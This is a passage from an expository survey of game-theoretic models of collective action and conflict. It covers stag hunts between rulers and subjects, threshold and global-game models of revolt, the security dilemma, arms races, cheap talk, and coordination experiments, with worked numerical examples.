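| Both groups are victims | B challenges | B acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| **A challenges** | 7, 7 | 4, 5 |
| **A acquiesces** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 |

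This is a stag hunt with a critical belief of only 1/3, so a ruler who robs everyone at once runs a considerable risk. A ruler who robs only A is much safer:

| Only A is a victim | B challenges | B acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| **A challenges** | 7, 7 | 4, 8 |
| **A acquiesces** | 5, 7 | 5, 8 |

B now does better by acquiescing whatever A does. A can see this, so it acquiesces too. The ruler can strengthen B's incentive by giving it 1 of the 3 he took, which leaves B with 9, more than it would have under a ruler who robbed nobody. B then prefers the bad outcome, unlike the hare hunters in a stag hunt, who would all rather be hunting stag.

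If the game is repeated, B has a reason to defend A, because B may need A's help later. Suppose the ruler robs one group at random each year, and the groups resist every transgression together until either fails to help, after which they never cooperate again. If B stays out of this year's challenge, it saves 1 now but loses an average of 1.5 a year from next year on. Helping A is therefore worthwhile if the game has at least a 40 percent chance of continuing from one year to the next. A ruler who expects joint resistance leaves both groups alone, so neither has to mount a challenge. But if B is confident that the ruler will only ever rob A, B loses nothing by staying out, and repeating the game does not help A.

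The groups also have to agree on what counts as a transgression. Weingast doubted that they would do so without help, because their circumstances differ. A constitution or a negotiated pact can act as a focal point by defining transgressions for them. Each group then knows which acts the other will resist, and officials stay within the limits because they would lose power by overstepping them. Weingast's main historical example is England. The Stuart kings had attacked the rights of one political faction with the support of the other, until James II turned on his own supporters and both factions joined to remove him in 1688. The settlement that followed listed the acts that a future king must not commit. But a list doesn't stop a ruler from buying off one group, so it protects A only while B values its own rights more than a share of A's property.

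Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, apply similar reasoning to law in general. They criticize many social scientists for equating law with a stable government that can enforce its rules. They cite two decades of largely failed attempts to build the rule of law in poor and transition countries as a sign that this view is incomplete.

Even if citizens agree on a line that the ruler must not cross, they need to find out at the same moment that the ruler has crossed it. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011), each citizen has different evidence about how well the ruler governs; one has seen a road repaired, for example, and another has seen a clinic close. A citizen who thinks the ruler deserves to fall cannot be sure that others agree, which weakens the threat of protest that is supposed to make the ruler govern well. When the evidence is poor, the threat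 is credible only if people sometimes rebel against a ruler who has done nothing wrong.

Elections ease both difficulties. Everyone knows the date and the rules, so everyone notices if the ruler cancels the vote or blatantly rigs it, and everyone knows that the others have noticed. The count also combines what citizens know separately. If a ruler loses, citizens learn how many of them want him gone, and if he expects them to rebel should he stay, he has reason to leave peacefully. This argument depends on the abuse being obvious. If officials secretly shift a few percent of the vote, each citizen has only a private suspicion, much as he did before there were elections.

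### Thresholds and hidden discontent

In these games people choose simultaneously, but real crowds build up over time, and latecomers can see who is already in the street. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, gives the standard account of this process. It defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before he does, which is the point where he begins to gain more than he loses by acting.

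Suppose a hundred people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two are enough for the next person, and eventually all hundred are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, because everyone else needs at least two others to go first. A newspaper would report a riotous mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among peaceful citizens in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical. An observer therefore cannot infer how angry people are from how many of them act.

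Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that this fragility depends on people following their thresholds exactly. A little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to the crowd's exact make-up, and so easier to predict. In the crowd that stopped at one rioter, if each of the other 99 people has a 1 percent chance of joining on impulse, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. Any second rioter is enough to set off all the rest.

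In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, Slee (2012) counted cascade models among the most influential ideas in the debate over the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings in the Middle East and North Africa that began in 2010. These models are easy to fit to an uprising after the fact, since some set of thresholds will produce almost any sequence of events. Predicting an uprising would require knowing the thresholds beforehand.

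The economist Timur Kuran argued that in a dictatorship nobody can know how much public opposition it would take for others to speak out. In *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989) he distinguished what people privately want from what they say they want. A person who dislikes the regime pretends to support it as long as the penalty for speaking out is greater than the discomfort of pretending. The penalty shrinks as public opposition grows, so each person has a threshold, the level of opposition at which he would stop pretending. He has good reason to hide this threshold from everyone, including pollsters and the police.

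Discontent can therefore spread widely without any outward sign. Suppose life gets so much worse for Granovetter's second crowd that everyone whose threshold was above 2 now has a threshold of 2. There is still only one protester, but if one more person joined him, the other 98 would follow. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise even the people who make them, and he later applied it to the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989.

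Hidden discontent is partly a problem of common knowledge, and the game theorist Michael Chwe studied how this problem depends on who talks to whom. Suppose four people each want to revolt if at least three of the four will, themselves included. Each knows only whether he and the people he talks to are willing. If they are arranged in a square and each talks to his two neighbours, each knows of three willing people, which is enough for a revolt. But he doesn't know whether the person in the opposite corner is willing. If that person is a loyalist, his neighbours each know of only two willing people and will stay at home. All four have the same doubt, so nobody revolts.

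If we move one link, three of the people can all talk to each other, while the fourth talks to only one of them. The three know one another's thresholds and know that they all know them, so they revolt. The fourth knows of only one other willing person and stays at home. With four links, a ruler who wants to prevent revolt should prefer the square to the triangle, even though everyone in the square hears from two other people.

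In *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (1999), Chwe also qualified Granovetter's result by showing that the great influence of people with low thresholds depends on communication running one way, from those who act early to those who act late. When people can talk back and forth before anyone acts, a group with moderate thresholds can start together without anyone whose threshold is 0. Chwe also found that close-knit ties, in which a person's friends are also friends with each other, help revolt when few participants are needed, while looser ties that reach further across the population work better when many are needed.

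### How strong a regime has to be

These models take thresholds as given, but the regime-change game derives them from the payoffs and from what people know about the regime. It extends the two-hunter global game to a whole population. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) sets out the usual version. Each member of a very large population either attacks the regime or stays at home. The regime falls if the share who attack is at least θ (theta), its strength. An attacker gets 1 − c if the regime falls and −c if it survives, where c is the cost of attacking and lies between 0 and 1. Anyone who stays at home gets 0.

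The game leaves out Tullock's free rider because only attackers share in the gain. Attacking is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the probability that the regime will fall is at least c. The reward of 2 and punishment of 3 in the earlier example correspond to a c of 0.6.

A regime with θ of 0 or less collapses even if nobody attacks, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everybody does. If everyone knows that θ lies in between, there are the two familiar equilibria: everyone attacks and wins, or everyone stays at home. But if each person estimates θ with a private error, and beforehand considered every strength equally likely, there is only one equilibrium. People attack if their estimate is below some cutoff x\*, and the regime falls if its true strength is at most some level θ\*.

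Three steps give the value of θ\*:

1. A regime with strength θ\* is on the edge of falling, so the share of people who attack it is exactly θ\*. These are the people with estimates below x\*, whose errors are smaller than x\* − θ\*.
2. A person whose estimate is exactly x\* is indifferent, so he must think that the regime will fall with probability c. It will fall if its strength is below θ\*, which is the case if his own error is larger than x\* − θ\*.
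3. An error is either smaller or larger than x\* − θ\*, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Hence θ\* + c = 1, or **θ\* = 1 − c**.

When c is 0.6, the regime falls only if its strength is at most 0.4. Every regime with a strength between 0.4 and 1 survives, even though its subjects could bring it down by attacking together and would all gain by doing so. The size of the errors does not affect this result. The result still holds approximately if people do not start out thinking all strengths equally likely, as long as their private estimates are very accurate.

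Turnout changes abruptly around the dividing line. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. A regime of strength 0.35 then faces an attack by about 77 percent of the population and falls. A regime of strength 0.45 faces an attack by about 11 percent and survives. The payoffs are the same in both countries, and toppling the second regime takes only an additional tenth of the population.

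Some people will attack the regime no matter what they expect others to do. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) calls them partisans and assumes that the other citizens know how many there are, but that the regime does not know this when it chooses its propaganda. If the partisans' share is α, the equations give θ\* = 1 − c(1 − α) as the strength of the strongest regime that falls. The table shows this threshold.

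| Cost of attacking (c) | No partisans | 10% partisans | 25% partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Partisans make the most difference where people have the most to lose by attacking, because few others would have attacked without them. They also embolden their neighbours to attack when they would previously have judged the regime too strong.

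How much people hate the regime enters the formula only through what they personally gain or lose by attacking. To that extent the game agrees with Tullock. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, write the same threshold as b/(1 + b), where b is the benefit of taking part in a successful coup divided by the cost of taking part in a failed one. They fit the game to coup attempts between 1950 and 2021.

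The game as described is played once. Angeletos and colleagues let people attack repeatedly and found that a failed attack protects the regime for a time. If a regime survives when c is 0.6, everyone learns that its strength is above 0.4, and everyone knows that the others have learned it too. From then on there is always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks again, and without new information it is the only one. As people gather fresh private information, a second attack can become possible, though it need not happen. A country can therefore pass from a quiet period, in which no attack could occur, to a tense period, in which a change of mood would be enough to start an attack, although the regime is no weaker. The regime's strength may determine whether it eventually falls, but it does not determine when or after how many attacks.

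### What rulers and their opponents can manipulate

A ruler can change c most directly. If harsher sentences raise it from 0.6 to 0.8, regimes with strengths between 0.2 and 0.4 survive instead of falling, and the ruler carries out few of the sentences because few people attack. He can also try to change what people believe about his strength. This is harder to analyse because people who know he has a motive to mislead them will discount what they hear.

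In *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, Edmond (2013) studied a regime that can secretly spend resources to make every citizen's information look more favourable than the truth. Citizens know it may be doing this but cannot observe how much. A regime too weak to survive either way does not do this, and a very strong one does not need to. Only regimes in between manipulate information, so a citizen who sees signs of strength cannot tell whether the regime is strong or is one of these.

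Edmond found that better information can help either the regime or its opponents. If the number of sources stays the same and each is accurate enough, the regime becomes harder to overthrow. If the number of sources grows, the regime has to spend more on distorting them and usually becomes easier to overthrow. The exception is a regime with strong economies of scale in controlling information, where corrupting many sources costs little more than corrupting a few. On this account, a single national broadcaster helps a dictator more than many small independent outlets do, even if the broadcaster's reports are clearer.

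Lukyanov and Makhmudova add an opposition leader who spreads counter-propaganda, and they assume that citizens take what they hear at face value. The regime and the leader both choose their messages before knowing how many partisans there are, so neither can be sure how large the attack will be. In this model, a regime on the brink of collapse gives up propaganda, while the opposition keeps going. A regime that survives gets its strength minus the size of the attack. At the brink this is zero, so the regime has no reason to spend on propaganda. The opposition continues because it gets a fixed prize if the regime falls. The regime's payoff is a doubtful description of what dictators face, since many would be imprisoned or killed if they lost power. A ruler with that much at stake would have the strongest reason to spend on propaganda just when he was about to fall.

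Rulers who can shape information as they please do best by spreading private doubts. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) identifies the best policy for a ruler who can commit in advance to any rule for informing people. Under this policy, some people learn the regime's true strength and others hear that it is slightly stronger. Those who hear the truth cannot be sure that they have, or that their neighbours heard the same thing, and this doubt undermines the attack. A public announcement always works less well for the ruler because it leaves no such doubt.

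A visible defence also gives citizens information, because they can ask what kind of ruler would need troops in the streets. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006), in *Signaling in a Global Game*, analysed this problem for currency crises and bank runs, where the defender is a central bank. An earlier version, *Coordination and Policy Traps*, showed that the defender mounts a costly defence only when its position is moderately strong. People who see the defence can therefore infer that the defender is neither hopeless nor secure, but not what other people will do. They may all retreat at a given show of force or all ignore it, and either response is stable if everyone expects it. The defender has to do whatever people expect of it, and the game has several equilibria, whereas the simpler game has only one.

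Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, analysed an example in which a policymaker can intervene early to make an attack less appealing. When people's private information is fairly poor, the ability to signal this way helps a policymaker in a strong position and harms one in a weak position.

Revolutionaries can send signals as well. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita 2010) explains violence by a small vanguard as an attempt to change people's beliefs about how widely others oppose the government. Attacks succeed more often where many people sympathize with the attackers, so a wave of attacks suggests that opposition is common. The model has one equilibrium in which this can lead to revolution and another in which people never respond to violence and revolution never occurs. In the second, a vanguard achieves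 nothing even if the population is just as hostile to the government as in the first.

### When one rebel puts off another

All these models of revolt treat participation as a strategic complement, meaning that each person who joins makes others more willing to join. This need not hold if people are unsure whether the revolution would improve their lives. In *Collective action with uncertain payoffs*, Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2011) study citizens who each have some private information about how the new order would compare with the old. They find that someone who is too willing to revolt reduces other people's incentive to join him.

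A citizen deciding whether to revolt has to consider the cases in which his choice matters. Suppose a revolt needs two people, and the first thinks the new regime is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. He would gain 1 if it were better and lose 1.2 if it were worse. If he revolts alone, he loses 0.2. His expected gain from revolting depends on what sort of partner he has.

| Partner | Revolts if the new regime would be better | Revolts if it would be worse | First citizen's expected gain from revolting |
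|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 30% | 0% | −0.02 |
| Selective | 80% | 20% | +0.18 |
| Eager | 100% | 100% | −0.10 |

The first citizen stays at home if his partner is timid, because he would probably be left to revolt alone. He revolts if his partner is selective, since that partner will usually join only if the new regime is worth having. An eager partner would be ideal in an ordinary stag hunt because he always joins. But this partner would revolt whether or not the new regime is worth having, so his participation is no evidence that the revolution is a good idea. The first citizen therefore stays at home with an eager partner, for fear that they would succeed in installing a regime that isn't worth having.

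## Models of peace: why armed states hold back

Two armed states stay at peace only if they coordinate, whereas a ruler stays in power when subjects fail to do so. Even if both states prefer peace to victory, they can still go to war because each fears that the other will attack.

Suppose peace is worth 4 to each of two states, striking first is worth 3 and being struck is worth 0, while each gets 1 if both strike at once. A state loses 1 by striking a peaceful rival and also loses 1 by holding back when the rival strikes, so the critical belief p* is 1/2. If a new weapon raises the value of striking first to 3.5, p* rises to 2/3. A state that is 60 percent sure its rival will hold back would have held back before but now strikes, although it still prefers peace. If striking first were worth more than 4, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

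### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into a war neither wanted. The version in his book *The strategy of conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left. But the burglar may fire first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot.

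In Schelling's first model, this fear does not feed on itself, although it seems that it should. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, suffering one costs h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or accident, and both sides know these chances. A side should hold back as long as the other's chance of attacking is below 1 − h, which is the rule for the critical belief in different symbols. If h is one half, a 20 percent chance of an irrational attack on each side makes both worse off but gives neither a reason to strike. With the same h, if one side's chance rises above 50 percent, the other strikes to forestall it, and the first side, knowing this, strikes too, so war is certain.

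Fear builds up gradually if each side relies on a warning system that can make mistakes. A radar crew that demands less evidence before reporting an attack will miss fewer real attacks, but it will also mistake more seagulls for bombers. If a false alarm can set off a real attack, a side that lowers its standard of evidence becomes more dangerous to the other, which gives the other a reason to lower its own. Both would be safer with less sensitive alarms. But neither can observe how long the other will wait to be sure, and neither could punish the other for breaking an agreement to wait, because it would discover the breach only when war began.

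Schelling therefore favoured remedies that both sides can see. A rich country might pay to improve its enemy's warning system, since an enemy with a reliable alarm is less likely to attack by mistake. He compared this to two business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

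Schelling also judged weapons by whether they could destroy the other side's weapons. A missile that can only hit cities gives its owner no reason to strike first, because the victim can still retaliate. By this reasoning, larger arsenals can be safer, contrary to the usual advice to limit missile numbers. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country starts with 200, an enemy needs 200 to reduce its arsenal to 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs 800, and if it starts with 800, the enemy needs 2,400. Two countries with 800 missiles each therefore have less to fear from a surprise attack than two with 200 each.

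### Offence, defence and what rivals can see

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, took the danger of such spirals as given and asked, "why are we not all dead?" Part of his answer is that states are less vulnerable than people. A state that can survive a first attack can wait to see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe on its island and could tolerate upheavals on the Continent, while Austria, with strong powers on every side, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

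Jervis adds that a starving hunter who can save himself with a hare will probably desert the stag hunt even if he trusts his companions. Salter's claim that scarcity makes hunters cooperate is based on walrus hunters who had nothing else to eat. The two claims are compatible because danger makes cooperation harder only if acting alone offers some protection from it.

How much protection it offers depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Jervis says offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. A stronger offence raises the payoff of striking first and can lower the payoff of being struck. The table applies this to the opening example, with peace still worth 4 and a simultaneous attack worth 1.

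| Military conditions | Striking first (T) | Being struck (S) | Critical belief (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence well ahead | 2 | 0.5 | 1/5 |
| Roughly even | 3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Offence ahead | 3.5 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Offence far ahead | 4.5 | 0 | None: prisoner's dilemma |

Governments act on what they believe these payoffs to be. In 1914, the continental powers thought that whichever army moved first could break up the other's mobilization and win quickly. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if they had known this, each army would have rushed to its own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. The navies' behavior supports his argument. Everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts protected a fleet in port, so each navy began the war by preparing to defend itself. But Jervis admits that Germany's ill-chosen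 policy explains much of what happened, and that his theory can't easily explain why the same powers avoided war in several earlier crises.

Jervis's second condition is whether a state can tell its rival's defensive arms from offensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade another country, and Russia's broad railway gauge hindered armies crossing its border in either direction. If defensive arms look different, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and other states get warning when a state starts to build offensive arms. Jervis combined the two conditions into four cases.

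| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Arms races and pressure to strike first, as in Europe before 1914 | Some mutual alarm, but states can be secure together, as in most of history |
| **They look different** | Attack may pay, but an aggressor gives warning | Hardly any danger, as in Europe after 1900 if leaders had understood the new weapons |

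The Washington naval agreements of 1922 were meant to move Japan and the United States towards the safest case. Japan accepted a navy three fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each could then defend its home waters but would have had trouble attacking the other's.

The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga doubted that negotiators could ever distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, since a weapon looks like one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at." Jervis replies that clear cases exist even if many weapons fall between them. Heavy mobile artillery is mainly useful for breaking through fortifications, while fixed guns can only protect the ground around them. A harder problem is that an aggressor also wants defences. In 1936, Germany's foreign minister expected fortifications in the west to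 stop France from coming to Central Europe's aid.

When rivals can't tell each other's intentions from their weapons, Jervis recommends inspections and a series of small agreements instead of one large one. Each side can then check whether the other has kept its word before risking more, and neither gains enough from a single betrayal to make it worth losing the remaining agreements.

### How a few aggressors can ruin restraint

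Schelling's players know how likely the other is to attack, but governments usually have to guess whether a rival wants peace. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) modeled two governments that decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows the drawbacks it would face if it built them, including the expense, the political trouble and the other plans it would have to give up, but not the drawbacks its rival would face.

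If neither government arms, both get 0. A government that arms pays its cost c, and it gains μ (mu) if the other is unarmed. An unarmed government loses d if the other arms, and d is more than anyone's cost of arming. If c lies between μ and d, the government wants to arm only if its rival does, as in a stag hunt. If c is less than μ, the government is a committed aggressor and arms whatever the other does. A government that thinks its rival will arm with probability q should arm if its own cost is below μ + q(d − μ).

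Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, d is 12 and μ is 0.1, so only 1 percent of governments are committed aggressors. Because these will certainly arm, any government with a cost below about 0.22 should arm too, which raises the share that arms to 2.2 percent. Governments with costs up to 0.36 should then arm as well. The share reaches about 10 percent after five rounds, 30 percent after ten and 100 percent after seventeen. In the only equilibrium, both governments are certain to arm, even though there is a 98 percent chance that each would have preferred to stay unarmed if the other did.

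Jervis blamed such spirals partly on leaders who do not understand them, but the governments in this model understand theirs perfectly. In Carlsson and van Damme's global game, the hunters' estimates are close together because both estimate the same value. Here the two governments' costs are independent, yet fear still spreads, because costs vary so much that some government is always only slightly more peaceful than those already certain to arm. If 1 percent were committed aggressors and all the others had costs between 5 and 10, fear would not spread beyond the 1 percent. In general, it spreads to everyone if, for every cost c, the share of governments with costs below c is at least c/d.

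The spiral also depends on secrecy on both sides. If one government's cost of arming becomes public, its rival knows whether it faces an aggressor, and the spiral stops. A peaceful government therefore has a reason to reveal its motives even if its rival reveals nothing.

### When talk helps

Aumann's objection to promises applies here, because every government in this model wants its rival unarmed. But Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which costless messages, or cheap talk, convey information. The most peaceful governments say "dove", and so do the toughest, including the committed aggressors. Fairly tough governments in between say "hawk". If both governments say "hawk", neither arms. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", the most peaceful hold back and the toughest arm.

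A fairly tough government says "hawk" to learn what its rival will do. Arming costs it too little for it to gamble on the rival's sincerity, but it would still rather not arm needlessly. After saying "hawk", it can always match its rival's choice. Its message also helps the doves by separating the fairly tough governments from the rest. The remaining governments are either the toughest or the peaceful ones, with none in between to spread fear from one group to the other.

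In Baliga and Sjöström's model, with the costs in the example, about 80 percent of governments are sincere doves, 15 percent are insincere doves and 5 percent are hawks. When governments can talk, neither arms in about 63 percent of pairs, whereas without talk both always arm. In another 24 percent, an insincere dove arms against a sincere one. If only one government in a thousand were a committed aggressor, both would hold back about 85 percent of the time. As aggressors become rarer still, the chance of an arms race approaches zero. However, some peaceful governments will always fall victim to aggressors, because no aggressor has a reason to identify itself.

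Baliga and Sjöström find examples of these strategies in history. In 1912, Britain sincerely wanted to avoid a battleship race, and Winston Churchill then proposed a pause in building for 1913, but Germany took a hawkish stance. In 1935, Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's but did not intend to keep to the limit. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that both sides were sincere in the test ban treaty of 1963. These cases show that governments have used such strategies, but not that the equilibrium explains the results. The model's oddest prediction is that two self-declared hawks will both disarm. The closest example is Ronald Reagan, who denounced the Soviet Union and later concluded arms control talks with it, but he is only one of the two hawks the prediction requires.

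Talk can fail even under these conditions, because there is also an equilibrium in which both sides ignore every message. Talk is also useless in a prisoner's dilemma. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, studied crises in which a threatened state can do more than stand firm or back down, for example by arming, changing its alliances or striking first. He found that costless statements in such crises can change what adversaries believe about each other's intentions.

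### Concessions an aggressor would not make

A government whose words aren't believed can try to reassure a suspicious rival by giving something up. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) analysed when this works. He defined trust as the belief that another state would rather return cooperation than exploit it. His central result is that reassurance can work if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. He used the theory to examine Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War.

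Suppose each state in the opening example is 45 percent sure that the other is peaceful. That is below the critical belief of 1/2, so both strike and each gets a payoff of 1. But one of them can first withdraw the tanks it would need for an invasion, which makes it less secure and lowers its payoff by 0.6. An aggressor would value a full surprise attack at 5, but both peace and an attack without the tanks at only 1.5. If it withdrew the tanks, it would get at most 1.5 minus the 0.6, or 0.9, which is less than the 1 it gets if both sides strike. An aggressor therefore keeps its tanks, so a rival that sees the tanks leave can infer that the other state is peaceful.

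The peaceful state gets 3.4 if its rival is also peaceful and loses 0.6 if the rival attacks. If it is 45 percent confident that the rival is peaceful, its expected payoff is 1.2, so the withdrawal is worth the risk. If withdrawing lowered a state's payoff by only 0.1, an aggressor would gain by copying it, so a withdrawal would not show that a state was peaceful. If it lowered the payoff by 1, a peaceful state with this much confidence would not risk it. If each state were less than about 29 percent confident that the other was peaceful, no withdrawal would work, because any that an aggressor would not copy would be too risky for a peaceful state.

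International relations scholars disagree about how often states can find a concession in the right range. Offensive realists think that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even peaceful ones end up competing. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. This supports the logic of costly signals, but it doesn't show that real governments can find suitable ones.

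How much trust two states need, and how much they must give up to signal peaceful intent, depends on the military situation. When defence has a large advantage over attack, p* in the example is only 1/5, so even rivals who are fairly suspicious of each other can hold back without any signal. They need more trust as the gain from a first strike grows. Withdrawing forces signals peaceful intent and also reduces that gain. Rivals who can't observe each other's forces don't have this option, because a withdrawal they can't check is no more convincing than a promise.

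### Why more weapons can deter or provoke

In Kydd's theory, withdrawing tanks makes peace safer, whereas deterrence theory holds that more weapons prevent war by making it more terrible. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010), Chassang and Padró i Miquel tried to explain why the evidence seems to support both views. Most scholars think nuclear weapons helped keep the Cold War from becoming a direct war, but there is also wide agreement that semi-automatic weapons fuel civil wars in Africa.

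In one model, two groups decide in each period whether to stay peaceful or attack. Peace lasts until one attacks, and each then gets a payoff that depends on who struck first. If both know exactly what peace is worth, lasting peace is possible whenever it is worth at least as much as a surprise attack. In that case, more weapons always help sustain peace, because they reduce what even a successful attacker gets.

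The result changes if each group estimates the value of peace with a small private error, as in a global game. When the two groups are equally strong, peace then lasts only if it is risk-dominant, which requires p* to be below 1/2. The payoff from being attacked now matters too, because neither group can be sure the other will hold back. Weapons can weaken the motive to attack a peaceful neighbour while strengthening the motive to attack before the neighbour does. The payoffs below show how this could happen.

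| Weapons | Peace | Striking first | Both strike | Being struck | Critical belief (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Many rifles | 4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.60 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4 | −8 | −9.5 | −10 | 0.04 |

Rifles make a surprise attack slightly less attractive but much worse to suffer, so each group needs more confidence that the other will hold back before it does so itself. In a nuclear war, everybody loses almost everything, and striking first saves very little. The nuclear result assumes that the advantage of striking back at once, instead of being caught by surprise, shrinks as arsenals grow. If a first strike could destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, that assumption would be false, and Schelling's worry about vulnerable weapons would apply again.

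Private uncertainty also overturns two other conclusions. When the value of peace is certain, giving one group more weapons than the other can only make peace harder, because the stronger group is more tempted to attack. Under strategic risk, inequality can help, because the stronger group has little to fear and the weaker one gains little by striking first, though the weaker group still needs enough weapons to make conquest unattractive. The second conclusion concerns peacekeepers who are expected to arrive late. Under certainty, they encourage attacks because they shorten the war that would punish an aggressor. Under strategic risk, they can also reassure a group that fears a surprise attack.

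Increasing the losses from war can also change the kind of game. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that aggressive choices are strategic complements when conflict brings small losses and moving first brings a large advantage, and strategic substitutes otherwise. Reassurance makes sense when they are complements, but when they are substitutes, as in chicken, a government that looks too eager for peace invites pressure.

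### The bargaining objection

These models mostly leave out what the states are quarrelling over. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that an explanation of war has to begin with that dispute. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. If they can bargain and compensate each other, rational states go to war only because they have private information, can't divide what they want or can't commit themselves to a settlement. For example, a state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms and end up fighting a rival that thinks it is bluffing, which a promise not to strike first would do little to prevent.

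Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. Each expects 40 from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40. It seems they should agree on one without needing to trust each other.

Defenders of the assurance model can reply that the states still have to trust each other to keep the settlement. Suppose striking first raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent. Under an equal division, peace is worth 50 to each state, striking first 45, a simultaneous attack 40 and being struck first 35. This is a stag hunt with a p* of 1/2. If striking first raised the chance of winning to 65 percent, each state would expect 55 from striking first. No division of 100 can give both states 55, so at least one of them would always prefer to attack. This is the kind of commitment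 problem Fearon described, caused by the first-strike advantage that worried Schelling and Jervis.

In the same example, a conflict of interest makes mistrust worse. Suppose the first-strike advantage is the smaller one and the settlement gives one state 46 and the other 54. Both still prefer the settlement to any attack, but the first state now has to be 83 percent sure that its rival will hold back, while the second needs to be only 36 percent sure. Hard bargaining can therefore produce an agreement that both sides want but that one doesn't trust its rival enough to keep.

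Chassang and Padró i Miquel also reply that their model includes private information and a commitment problem, so it meets Fearon's conditions. These replies show that fear can cause a war between states that would rather have peace, but not how many wars began that way. Baliga and Sjöström say that they assume mutual distrust and can't settle whether it causes more wars than a failure to deter aggressors. Jervis's example of the danger of mistaking an aggressor for an insecure state is British policy in the 1930s, which would have suited an insecure Germany but, in his words, "helped destroy Europe" because Hitler wanted conquest.

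A government that doesn't know which kind of rival it has can reduce the risk of both errors by buying arms that are useful only for defence. These help against an aggressor and should not frighten a peaceful neighbour. But in a paper on such weapons, Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that defensive arms also limit retaliation. If only one country acquires them, it has less to fear from starting a war, so its neighbours may have reason to worry about its defensive weapons as well as its offensive ones.

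## Laboratory experiments on coordination and resistance

A historian can rarely establish whether two governments that went to war would both have preferred peace, so the war doesn't show whether they were in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides which game people play by setting how much money each combination of choices earns them. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford 1998) describes the usual design. People play the same game many times, anonymously and with changing partners, so that each round resembles a single meeting between strangers. The experimenter announces the rules publicly at the start to make them as close to common knowledge as a laboratory can.

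### Large groups and pairs

The best-known stag hunt experiment with many players comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds, and in each round every student chose a number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times his own number. The table gives some of the results.

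| Your number | Lowest in the group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **4** | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **1** | – | – | $0.70 |

Any of the seven numbers is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. A student who chooses a lower number than the rest loses 20 cents for each step down and saves only 10, and one who chooses a higher number wastes the extra effort.

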